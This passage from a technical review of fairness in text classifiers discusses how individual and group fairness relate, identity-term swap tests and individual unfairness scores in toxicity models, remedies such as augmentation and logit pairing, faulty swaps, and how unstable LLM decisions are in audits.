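Their example concerns loan advertisements. Group $S$ makes up a tenth of the population, and $T$ is everyone else. People fall into a low-credit-score cluster and a high-credit-score cluster, with 90% of $S$ but only 10% of $T$ in the low one. If the distance between people is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters, the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.80, because 80% of $S$ would have to move to the high cluster to match $T$. A lender that shows the better offer only to people in the high cluster, and to all of them, treats similar people identically, but 10% of $S$ and 90% of $T$ see the offer.

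The theorem also implies that a swap test is more informative about groups when more of their texts match. Suppose the distance between two texts is 0 if they differ only in their identity terms and 1 otherwise. The Earthmover distance is then the share of one group's texts that have no counterpart among the other's. In a set of template sentences, every sentence about $a$ has a counterpart about $b$, so the distance is 0 and equal scores within pairs guarantee equal averages. If only 70% of the texts have counterparts, the averages can differ by up to 0.30. Almost no real comments match word for word apart from the identity terms, so the theorem guarantees very little about their averages.

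Other work relies on the same condition. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to collect fairer data, finds that its form of individual fairness leads to group fairness if the groups have the same distribution of contexts, meaning the information a prediction may legitimately use. *CAFP* (2026) proposes averaging a model's predictions over both values of the protected attribute. This removes the swap effect by construction, but the proof that it yields statistical parity assumes that the other features are independent of the attribute and that the two groups are the same size.

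If the groups do differ, a developer can't simply add parity as a further requirement. Dwork and colleagues point out that in the loan example, parity and the Lipschitz condition together leave only trivial solutions, such as showing everybody the same mix of offers. They suggest keeping parity and enforcing the Lipschitz condition only within each group. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity violates the Lipschitz condition, no matter how large the constant is.

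### A bound on sensitivity

Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, replace the swap with a derivative. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so one can calculate how fast the score changes when those numbers change slightly. Let $J_{k,i} = |\partial f_k / \partial x_i|$ be this rate for class $k$ and input number $i$. Their measure is

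$$P = \mathbf{w}^{\top} J \, \mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ weights the classes and $\mathbf{v}$ the inputs. Each set of weights adds up to 1, and a tester interested in gender can put all the weight in $\mathbf{v}$ on gendered words.

They prove that $P \le L$ for a classifier trained to satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant $L$. Distance here is the ordinary distance between lists of numbers, so swapped texts are no longer at distance zero. If $L = 0.1$ and the lists for two identity terms are 3 apart, the condition allows their scores to differ by up to 0.3. A small $P$ also does not guarantee a small IU, because a score that changes little near "gay" can still be very different at "straight".

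A second theorem states that $P = 0$ for any classifier that satisfies statistical parity, but it gives no bound on group disparity. Krishna and colleagues define parity as $f(x_p, x_l) = f(x_p', x_l)$, where $x_p$ stands for the protected features and $x_l$ for all the others. This condition compares predictions before and after a swap, whereas the usual definition compares rates for whole groups. Under the usual definition the theorem would be false. The insurance price $X - A$ from the previous section is a counterexample, since both groups pay the same on average but the price changes under a bare swap. The theorem therefore shows only that two ways of measuring dependence on identity terms agree.

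### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity

Researchers have debated at length a similar claim about counterfactual fairness in the causal sense of Kusner and colleagues. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that this criterion is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which is much simpler.

They argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, and also the converse. A counterfactually fair prediction doesn't change with the group, so it varies only with the background factors $U$. These factors are independent of the group, so the predictions are too, which is demographic parity. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the background factor. A new predictor returns this factor. Changing a person's group doesn't change the factor, so the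 new predictor counts as counterfactually fair.

Their experiments suggest that the claim matters in practice. On three datasets, one of them about law students, two simple algorithms that enforce parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three algorithms built for counterfactual fairness.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) rejects the converse, that parity implies counterfactual fairness. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, objects that calling a quantity a background factor in a proof doesn't make it a cause of people's characteristics. His counterexample uses normal distributions, but a simpler one also works. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a test score of 0 and half a score of 1, and the predictor returns the score, so parity holds. The predictor is counterfactually fair if everyone would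 have had the same score as a member of the other group, but unfair to everybody if every 0 would have been a 1 and every 1 a 0. The data look the same in both cases, because nobody observes one person in both groups. In Silva's version, the unknown is the correlation between a person's two possible scores, and the predictor is fair only if that correlation is perfect.

Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already specified, and they limit their claim to cases where the analyst may build the model. Silva replies that the result then comes from the causal assumptions. His argument is stronger, since a criterion that any parity-satisfying predictor can meet by relabelling its output is no longer Kusner's. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity, but only for the simplest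 causal diagram. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for this implication in an appendix, including that the group and the observed features fully determine the background factors. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nevertheless repeats the equivalence as an established result.

Even the accepted direction doesn't carry over to swap tests such as individual unfairness (IU). *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this direction for a well-known case, in which a person's sex influences which university department they apply to. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, whatever their sex, and that 80% of men but 20% of women apply to the first. The university would then admit 52% of men and 28% of women. Changing the sex on an application form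 doesn't change the applicant's chance of admission, so IU is zero. But Kusner's test finds a difference, because a woman who had been a man would have been more likely to apply to the first department. A swap test holds the department fixed, as it holds the rest of a sentence fixed, so the whole 24-point gap is a context effect.

A tester of text classifiers can get a text's other score by running the swapped copy, whereas Silva's analyst can never observe a person's other possible score. If half the scores go up and half go down, IU will show these changes.

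### Which group measure matches depends on the source of the bias

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, replace the general claim of equivalence with a conditional one. Counterfactual fairness can match demographic parity, equalized odds, calibration or none of them, depending on how the association between group and label got into the data. (*Calibration* means that among cases with the same prediction, the same share turn out positive in every group.) They work out three cases:

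- *Measurement error.* The labels are wrong more often for one group. In their example, police bias affects which crimes get reported and prosecuted, but race does not affect who commits them. Counterfactual fairness then matches demographic parity.
- *Selection on the label.* The data include only some cases, and both the label and the group affect which ones. For instance, a dataset covers only patients who had lab work, which is more common among people with the disease and may also depend on their socioeconomic status. The match is equalized odds.
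- *Selection on the predictors.* A bank has data only on the people who chose to be its customers, and that choice depends on their finances and their group. The match is calibration.

They tested this on census income data, adding an artificial protected group and each kind of bias in turn. Their counterfactually fair predictor averages the predictions for both groups, much as *CAFP* does. The table shows how far this predictor was from satisfying each group measure, where 0 means the measure holds exactly.

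| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row only the predicted measure is close to zero. With measurement error, the predictor achieves almost perfect parity but is far from calibrated.

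The results need strong assumptions. Nothing in the causal model can influence the group, and neither the group nor the label can affect the other. Effects also can't cancel exactly, which rules out cases like the one above in which swaps move half the scores up and half down. Toxicity data could contain more than one of the three biases at once, since prejudiced raters introduce measurement error, and picking comments for rating because they look toxic or mention a group is a form of selection. The theorem is also hard to apply to swap tests because it links counterfactual fairness to parity only if the features that the group doesn't cause are also unconnected to the group in other ways. In a swap test those features are the rest of the sentence, and people write different sentences about different groups.

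### When the model switches to another clue

Jung, Yu and colleagues examined this obstacle in photographs in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026, first presented at NeurIPS 2024). They used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in portraits without changing anything else. Five people checked the results, and 230 of 720 edited celebrity portraits passed. The classifiers predicted whether the person was blond.

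Hair length correlates with features such as beards and hairlines, but those features don't cause it, so the editor leaves it unchanged. A classifier can therefore ignore a person's sex, pass the swap test and still treat men and women differently by relying on hair length. Jung and colleagues prove that for a counterfactually fair classifier, the difference in equalized odds can't exceed a measure of the classifier's sensitivity to such an attribute. They then compared ordinary training with two alternatives, the first of which adds a penalty for treating a photograph and its edited copy differently. The second uses the same penalty and also trains the classifier to imitate an ordinarily trained model's internal representations, averaged over both versions of the photograph.

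| Training method | Decisions that change with sex | Largest difference in equalized odds | Decisions that change with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 points | 15.27% |
| Penalty | 2.53% | 51.01 points | 20.37% |
| Penalty and imitation | 4.44% | 13.23 points | 10.85% |

The penalty cut the flip rate by three quarters, but the group difference grew and the classifier relied more on hair length. Jung and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot use one easy clue relies more on another. The combined method reduced all three figures but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. With 230 edited portraits, one percentage point is only about two photographs, so the small difference in flip rates between the two alternatives means little. The change in the group difference from 47 to 13 points is much harder to dismiss.

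In a second set of portraits, where the task was to recognise a smile, the penalty cut the flip rate from 18.06% to 9.20%, while the group difference rose slightly from 7.66 to 8.74 points. A method designed to reduce group differences cut the group difference to 2.15 points but left the flip rate at 16.07%. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, likewise found that methods for reducing one kind of gender bias in text models don't necessarily reduce another.

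In a comment, a word like "church" or "temple" would correspond to hair length, because it stays in the text when the identity terms are swapped. Training a toxicity classifier to ignore "Jewish" and "Christian" may therefore make it rely more on "temple".

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict at all

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews methods for balancing the two kinds of fairness. It illustrates the conflict between them with a classifier that uses a different threshold for each group. The separate thresholds equalise acceptance rates, but two nearly identical applicants can get different decisions.

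Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the conflict is about why the groups differ. Suppose applicants from one group have lower college admission test scores. An admissions panel that blames unjust obstacles can use a group measure that requires equal acceptance rates, or an individual measure with an adjusted distance, so that a score of 1500 from the disadvantaged group counts as similar to a score of 1600 from the other. A panel that attributes the difference to personal choices can also use either kind of measure. It can compare individuals' raw scores, or it can require calibration, a group measure that tolerates unequal acceptance rates. Conflict arises when someone combines raw scores with equal acceptance rates, because these rest on opposite assumptions about the cause of the difference.

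This is persuasive as an account of principles, and it is compatible with the impossibility theorems, which concern particular pairs of measures. It also exposes an assumption in swap tests, which leave the rest of the text unchanged and so treat everything outside the identity vocabulary as legitimate evidence, like the panel that compares raw scores. A low IU is therefore consistent with a large gap between groups. Whether the gap is unfair depends on why the texts differ and on whether the classifier reads them correctly.

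Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, would give up the individual criterion altogether. His main complaint is that nobody has a principled way to choose the distance $d$. A second algorithm could learn which characteristics matter, but then somebody has to make sure that this algorithm is fair. Several equally accurate models may also imply quite different distances, and human judges bring their own prejudices. Groups, by contrast, have base rates, the proportions of their members for whom the prediction should be positive. Eva's criterion, *base rate tracking*, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. He defends mainly the half of it that corresponds to the Lipschitz condition:

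$$\left| \bar f_a - \bar f_b \right| \le \left| r_a - r_b \right|,$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the base rates. In the invented moderation data, 20% of the comments about group A and 10% of those about group B were toxic, so the average scores may differ by at most 0.10. A gap of 0.20 would violate the criterion even if IU were zero.

Base rate tracking therefore tests the context effect, which IU leaves out. But it needs trustworthy labels, since prejudiced raters would distort the base rates. It also needs scores that work as probabilities, which Perspective's do not. Eva's objection to $d$ is weaker against a swap test, because the tester only has to judge which pairs deserve the same score.

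Eva concedes that base rate tracking misses some unfairness within a group. If an algorithm exchanges the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member, the group's average stays the same. He answers that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would detect the problem in many realistic cases. They can't detect all of it. In the earlier example, half of the texts about $a$ score 0.20 and half score 0.40. If the texts about $b$ are exactly the swapped copies, and all the texts are harmless, both groups have the same base rate and the same distribution of scores, so they have the same error rates at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.30, every decision flips when the identity term changes, but comparing the two groups as wholes would not reveal this.

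## Controlled experiments: swapping identity terms in toxicity classification

Measuring individual unfairness (IU) in a working classifier requires real comments, a list of identity terms, and rules for excluding comments where a swap would go wrong. Wang and colleagues applied such a procedure to five language models, and their results suggest roughly how large average IU is in practice.

### From comments to an average

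Wang and colleagues treat race, gender and religion separately. They apply the filters described earlier, which keep only comments that name a single group and contain no slurs, and randomly sample the same number of comments for each group. For each comment, they make copies that replace the group's terms with those of each other group, run the classifier on the original and its copies, and calculate IU. They then multiply the mean IU by 100.

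The Civil Comments sample has 2,000 comments per group for race and gender and 1,000 per group for religion, for totals of 4,000, 4,000 and 3,000. A second sample, called Jigsaw, has 800 comments for race, 1,600 for gender and 600 for religion. It comes from a 2019 competition on the data-science site Kaggle that also used comments from the Civil Comments platform, so it is not a fully independent check on the first. The vocabularies can be long, with 222 words for each gender.

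Wang and colleagues further trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled comments. They did no further training on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) or two versions of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). Instead, they gave these models a description of toxicity and asked them to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a sentence contained any. They left out models that reason in writing before they answer, so the study's figures don't cover the most capable models of 2026.

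The table gives average IU in percentage points.

| Model | Civil Comments: race | Gender | Religion | Jigsaw: race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.17 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| RoBERTa | 2.56 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 2.55 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2.13 | 2.94 | 3.83 | 2.39 | 3.00 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 2.55 | 2.41 | 3.32 | 3.05 | 2.31 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 3.27 | 3.40 | 4.74 | 3.31 | 3.47 | 5.52 |

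The two types of model are about equally sensitive to race, but on gender, the prompted models' figures are roughly four to six times those of the trained models on Civil Comments. A likely reason is that words such as "he" and "woman" appear in comments of every kind, so a model trained on thousands of such comments is unlikely to learn to link them with toxicity. Using a larger model doesn't help, since the larger Qwen3 model has a higher average IU than the smaller one in all six columns.

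The training data matter as much as the model. When Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on comments about race, gender and religion together, its individual unfairness for race on Civil Comments rose from 2.56 to 4.14, while its accuracy changed by no more than half a point.

The estimates seem consistent across samples. For the prompted models, average IU ranked four prompts in the same order on a separate validation set as on the test set. This is modest evidence, since there were only four prompts, but it suggests that a tester doesn't need thousands of comments to find the better prompt.

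### The first experiments and their remedies

Garg and colleagues measured the token fairness gap in small neural networks. They trained the networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested them on a private collection from another forum, where identity terms were more common. Of their 50 identity terms, they used 35 in training and held out 15 for a separate test.

They tested only texts of at most ten tokens (words or punctuation marks), because a swap is more likely to make sense in a short text. They also analysed non-toxic comments separately from toxic ones, because changing the group a comment names can change whether it is insulting.

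The experiment compared three ways of training a model to ignore identity terms:

- *Blindness* replaces every identity term with the same placeholder word. The model can tell that a comment names a group but not which group.
- *Augmentation* adds swapped copies to the training data, each with the same label as its original. A harmless comment about one group then teaches the model that the same comment about another group is harmless.
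- *Logit pairing* adds a penalty to the training objective whenever a comment and its copy get different results.

The penalty applies to the logit, the number $g(x)$ that the network computes before squeezing it into a score between 0 and 1. For each comment $x$ and one randomly chosen copy $x'$, training minimises

$$J(x) + \lambda \, |g(x) - g(x')|,$$

where $J$ is the ordinary prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example from the first section, the scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair costs $7.8\lambda$.

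In *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues repeated the experiment at Carleton College, using Civil Comments instead of the private collection. Both teams also tested their models on template sentences such as "I am a [term] person", where an identity term fills the slot. The table shows the average gap for the 35 training terms on non-toxic texts.

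| Training method | Garg and colleagues: comments | Templates | Zeng and colleagues: comments | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.239 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.024 | 0.164 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.102 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so its gap is zero. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, it scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, which means a threshold of 0.5 would flag both as toxic. The placeholder probably picks up the average association with toxicity of the terms it replaces. Logit pairing with λ = 5 scored both sentences at 0.14, which is a better result even though the gap is no smaller.

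Augmentation barely helped in the original experiment but helped a lot in the repeat. The number of copies may explain part of this difference. When Zeng and colleagues added every possible copy of each comment, up to 34, the gap was 0.024. When they added one random copy per comment, it was 0.056. The original paper doesn't specify how many copies it used.

Logit pairing can reduce accuracy on comments that contain identity terms, and overall performance figures can hide this. Garg and colleagues report the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But few comments in that test set contain identity terms. Among the comments that do, the model with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic ones that the ordinary model had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary model had missed. About a third of the 83 had asymmetric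 copies, where the two versions of the comment deserve different predictions. The drop in accuracy was worse in the repeat, where the model with a strong penalty achieved its small gap by predicting that most comments were non-toxic. The gap and average IU therefore mean little without a measure of accuracy on the same comments.

The original gap of 0.140, or 14 percentage points, is more than four times BERT's average IU for race. But the repeat, which used the same kind of network as the original, found less than half the gap on different comments, so the comparison with BERT doesn't show that classifiers improved by that much between 2018 and 2025. Garg and colleagues also tested only very short texts, in which one word counts for more, and swapped terms across categories, for example "Muslim" for "gay", while Wang and colleagues swapped only within race, gender or religion.

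### Lowering average IU in newer models

Wang and colleagues tried six remedies on BERT and RoBERTa, and only augmentation lowered average IU in all 24 combinations of model, training data and identity category. For BERT on Civil Comments, it cut average IU from 3.17 to 0.50 for race, from 0.66 to 0.50 for gender and from 1.27 to 0.90 for religion. Accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.6 points, and some differences between groups grew.

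The other remedies were less reliable. Balancing the numbers of toxic and harmless comments within each group lowered average IU in 58% of cases on Civil Comments and 75% on Jigsaw. A method that stops the network from concentrating on a few words lowered it in half the cases on Jigsaw but only a sixth on Civil Comments. Augmentation probably does better because its training swaps the same identity terms as the IU test, which also makes its low scores less impressive.

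For the prompted models, the most dependable remedy was one sentence telling the model not to rely on stereotypes or biases about race, gender or religion. It lowered average IU in all 18 cases. For Llama on Civil Comments, average IU fell from 2.94 to 1.13 for gender and from 3.83 to 1.71 for religion. Asking the model to imagine a world without such bias was less reliable. It raised IU for race and gender in Llama and the smaller Qwen3 model, but in the larger Qwen3 model it lowered IU for gender and religion more than the plain instruction did. Adding labelled examples to the prompt helped Llama but made both Qwen3 models worse.

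Small differences between remedies deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues tested several remedies on BERT and race in two separate experiments. Balancing the groups gave an average IU of 3.79 in one and 4.50 in the other, while balancing toxic and harmless comments within groups gave 4.43 and 3.05, so the order of the two remedies reversed. The most likely cause is retraining the model, which would mean that chance alone can move average IU by a point or more. The drop from 3.17 to 0.50 is well beyond that, and augmentation's two values, 0.50 and 0.55, are close.

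### Finding the predictions that depend on identity

A moderator can't tell from an average which predictions to distrust. Wang and colleagues tested whether explanation scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, could identify those predictions. *Occlusion*, for example, blanks out a word and measures how much the prediction changes. *Gradient* methods use derivatives, as Krishna and colleagues' sensitivity measure does.

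For each comment, they took the largest absolute score among the identity terms. They then correlated these scores with IU across comments, within each group and predicted class. For race on BERT, the best of 16 methods was a version of occlusion that ignores the direction of the change, with an average correlation of 0.66. On the smaller Qwen3 model, gradient methods were best, at 0.32, and several others were close to zero. Squaring these correlations suggests that the best methods' scores account for roughly 44% of the variation in IU on BERT and 10% on Qwen3.

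Even the weaker correlation is useful for sorting predictions. When Wang and colleagues split Qwen3's 4,000 predictions about race in half by gradient score, the upper half had an average IU of 5.02 points and the lower half 0.09. The overall average was 2.55, but for about half of the comments, the racial terms made practically no difference.

Asking Qwen3 about its own bias worked badly. It reported bias in only 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and those had an average IU of 0.065, against 2.59 for the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better at judging the same predictions. The 399 it flagged had an average IU of 4.42, against 2.35 for the others, but the gradient scores still separated the predictions much more strongly.

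A tester with a good list of swaps has little need for explanation scores, since computing the IU of a comment about race takes just one extra run of the classifier. The scores are more helpful when a term has no sensible replacement, because occlusion only has to remove the word.

### Templates and natural comments

Template sentences let the tester hold everything constant except the identity term. Every group appears in the same sentences, the tester can design the slot so that each term fits, and both versions have a known correct label. Natural comments have realistic length, wording and subject matter, but a swap may make the sentence unnatural, and nobody has labelled the altered version.

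Because the correct labels are known, we can tell which group is worse off. Wang and Song used the HateCheck sentence patterns that exist in the same form for seven groups, and compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six. This measure resembles IU, but it uses errors instead of scores and keeps the sign of the difference. Two of their four language models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%.

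The verdict changed with the group in 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful patterns, depending on the model. A pattern counts if its seven versions don't all get the same verdict, so these figures are not flip rates for pairs of versions.

Keeping the wording fixed also helps researchers identify false alarms about bias. On the full HateCheck set, the models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than about others. Wang and Song traced most of this difference to sentences with reclaimed slurs, and it largely disappeared when they compared identical sentence patterns.

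Templates are short and few, so their results can be a poor guide to real comments. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the ordinary model's gap was nearly four times as large on templates as on comments. This makes sense, because the identity term is much of the evidence in a five-word sentence. Remedies can even rank differently on templates than on comments. In the original experiment, augmentation slightly reduced the gap on comments, from 0.140 to 0.127, but increased it on templates, from 0.180 to 0.226.

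Measured bias also depends on how the templates are worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded published templates while keeping the meaning roughly the same. For toxicity they wrote 43 variants of five templates, changing "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" to "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]", for example. They then summed the absolute differences between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate. After the rewording, this total fell by 25% for false positives, from 7.69 to 5.78, and rose by 127% for false negatives, from 1.22 to 2.77. One of the five templates produced about 95% of the original sentences, so these totals mostly reflect a single phrase and its variants.

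Their test on sentiment analysis, which predicts whether a text is positive or negative, is closer to IU because it compares swapped pairs. They checked whether sentences about men and women got significantly different scores. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. A significant difference disappeared in nine, appeared in three, and reversed direction in one. The first 12 changes only crossed the threshold of statistical significance, which a small shift in the average can cause. The direction of the bias therefore changed much less often than the conclusions did.

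The largest effect of template wording appeared in a test of which words a language model expects in a blank. With "[person] is [trait]", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, while "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. Testers who use templates should therefore write several versions of each and report how much the results vary.

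### Gains on harmless text, losses on toxic text

A study of Dutch shows why testers also need to look at toxic texts. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 85 Dutch identity terms rather than simply translating an English list, because the groups targeted differ between countries. Moroccans are a frequent target in the Netherlands, while Sikhs hardly figure in Dutch hate speech.

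They found 2,649 social media posts that contained a listed term and made swapped copies in four ways:

- *Word lists* replace a term only with another of the same category and part of speech, such as one noun for a gender with another.
- *A likelihood filter* tries every term on the list and keeps the copies that a language model, GPT-2, considers at least as probable as the original.
- *Free rewriting* asks a large language model to find the identity term and choose a replacement.
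- *Guided rewriting* asks it to choose the replacement from the list of 85.

They used each set of copies to train BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT that already classified hate speech. For the fairness test, they put all 85 terms into 17 harmless templates, such as "hug [term]", and 17 toxic ones, such as "destroy [term]". This made 2,890 sentences. Their version of the token gap compares labels rather than scores, so it is in effect a flip rate. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test on real posts.

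| Training | Gap, harmless templates | Gap, toxic templates | Acceptable posts labelled correctly | Offensive posts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.11 | 72% | 91% |
| Word lists | 0.003 | 0.28 | 84% | 80% |
| Likelihood filter | 0.001 | 0.20 | 83% | 81% |
| Free rewriting | 0.011 | 0.26 | 83% | 81% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.001 | 0.32 | 81% | 80% |

All four methods nearly eliminated the gap on harmless templates but roughly doubled or tripled it on toxic ones. The average over both kinds still fell, from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, so a tester who saw only the average would report an improvement.

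Bauer and colleagues find the result counterintuitive and suggest that unrealistic copies added noise to the training data. The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation, that the retrained models became more lenient, passing more acceptable posts and recognising fewer offensive ones. A model that hardly ever flags harmless sentences will rarely change its label when the identity term changes. On toxic sentences, leniency makes the labels less consistent. If a model flags 94% of the versions of a toxic sentence, two randomly chosen versions get different labels about 11% of the time. If it flags only 80%, they differ 32% of the time. These rates of disagreement match the lowest and highest gaps in the toxic column, although the calculation assumes that all the toxic templates behave alike.

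Logit pairing had a similar side effect in the English experiments, where the models with the smallest gaps also missed more toxic comments. When a group receives a lot of abuse, a remedy that protects harmless comments about it may also leave more of that abuse online.

### Faulty swaps

Replacing words by rule sometimes produces a sentence that nobody would write. If the classifier changes its score, the odd wording may be the cause, not the identity. Such errors don't cancel out in average IU, because the formula takes absolute values. Suppose a classifier ignores identity, but one copy in ten is nonsense and scores 20 points higher or lower than the original. For race or gender, average IU would be 2 points, close to many of the figures that Wang and colleagues report for actual models.

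Grammar causes some of the faults. Dutch adjectives change their endings to match the noun, so a program that inserts "jong" (young) where the sentence needs "jonge" makes a mistake that can't arise in English. Many Dutch terms have different noun and adjective forms, but "Chinees" can be either, so one use can end up in a slot meant for the other. Bauer and colleagues expected the likelihood filter to reject ungrammatical copies, but it let many through.

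Bad swaps are harder to catch when a word has more than one sense, because the result can still be grammatical. Zeng and colleagues give the example of "black car" becoming "transgender car". In Dutch, "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black") means to discredit someone, and guided rewriting turned it into the meaningless "iemand wit maken" ("to make someone white"). Free rewriting replaced the colours of a football club with terms for levels of education. Since "black" and "white" are everyday colour words, this problem probably inflates average IU for race more than for religion.

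Other swaps fail because the new term doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. The likelihood filter changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young", and the word lists changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina". Free rewriting usually replaced a term with one from the same category, such as one gender with another, and it could repair the grammar around the new term. But it can also change other words, and then the identity term is no longer the only difference between the two texts.

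Texts with several identity terms create a further problem. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example "He and his friends are too jovial". Changing only "he" or only "his" leaves a sentence that seems to be about two people. Religious terms cause the same problem, as in the earlier example "Jews go to church". Lohia therefore changes related terms together, such as "the white man" to "the black woman", as well as one at a time.

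With a simple classifier trained on online comments, this raised the flip rate from 3.11% to 4.38%. Lohia interprets the increase as unfairness that single swaps had missed. However, the rate could not have fallen, because he counts a text as flipped if any of its copies gets a different label, and his method keeps all the single swaps and adds more. His word list also contains pairs that change much more than identity. It replaces "god" with "devil", "holy" with "unholy" and, under disability, "treatment" with "no-treatment". After such a swap, a different prediction may be a correct response to the sentence's new meaning.

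Faulty copies do more damage in a test than in training, because in a test each one directly affects the result. The likelihood filter produced some of the worst Dutch sentences, yet the model trained on them had the lowest average gap of the four. That model also had the most copies to train on, 49,104 against 15,175 to 21,562 for the other methods, so quantity may have made up for the mistakes.

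The safest precaution is to exclude texts in which a swap is likely to go wrong, but the average then covers only the texts that remain. The ten-token limit excludes most ordinary comments. Wang and colleagues keep only comments that name a single group. This avoids swaps that turn "Muslims hate Christians" into "Christians hate Christians", but it also excludes every comment that sets one religion against another from their averages.

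## Audits of moderation services and large language models

A language model may answer the same question differently the second time because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the term *instability floor* for the rate at which a model changes its decision when the input stays the same. Auditors need this rate to judge whether a flip rate of 10% is high.

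### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote 16 fictitious patient cases and had a language model handle each one in five steps. The model rated the patient's urgency, ordered tests, reconsidered the case after seeing the results, prescribed drugs and wrote up the case. They took six yes-or-no decisions from its answers, such as whether to admit the patient and whether to prescribe an opioid.

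Each case was run ten times with the patient's description unchanged. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 cases with six decisions each gave 4,320 comparisons. The main model, which identified itself as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of them, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

The floor was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, a decision for which the model had no criteria to follow. Most of the instability came from a few contested cases. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same result all ten times.

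Five other models had floors between 2.5% and 23.7%. Qwen3 and Phi-3 Mini were at the two extremes, though each has about 4 billion parameters and they are the smallest models in the group whose size is public. Neither a model's size nor the company that made it predicted the floor, so an auditor has to measure it for the system under test.

A pilot shows how a flip rate can mislead. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions compared with the reference description, but repeating the reference description word for word changed 5 of 24. An auditor who hadn't run the repeat might have reported the 6 changes as discrimination. The pilot had only four cases and a wording error in one prompt, so Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about bias from it.

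### What a real effect adds to the floor

Bellibatlu and colleagues show why subtracting the floor from the flip rate does not give the effect of identity. For one case and one yes-or-no decision, let $p$ be the probability that the model outputs yes for the original and $q$ the probability that it outputs yes for the swapped copy.

Two runs of the original disagree if the first gives yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the floor for the original is $2p(1-p)$. The floor for the copy is $2q(1-q)$. The original and the copy disagree with probability

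$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq.$$

The average of the two floors is

$$\frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} = p + q - p^2 - q^2.$$

Subtracting the average floor from the probability of a flip leaves $p^2 + q^2 - 2pq$, which is $(q-p)^2$. Therefore

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \text{average floor} + (q-p)^2.$$

The flip rate equals the floor plus the square of the swap's effect.

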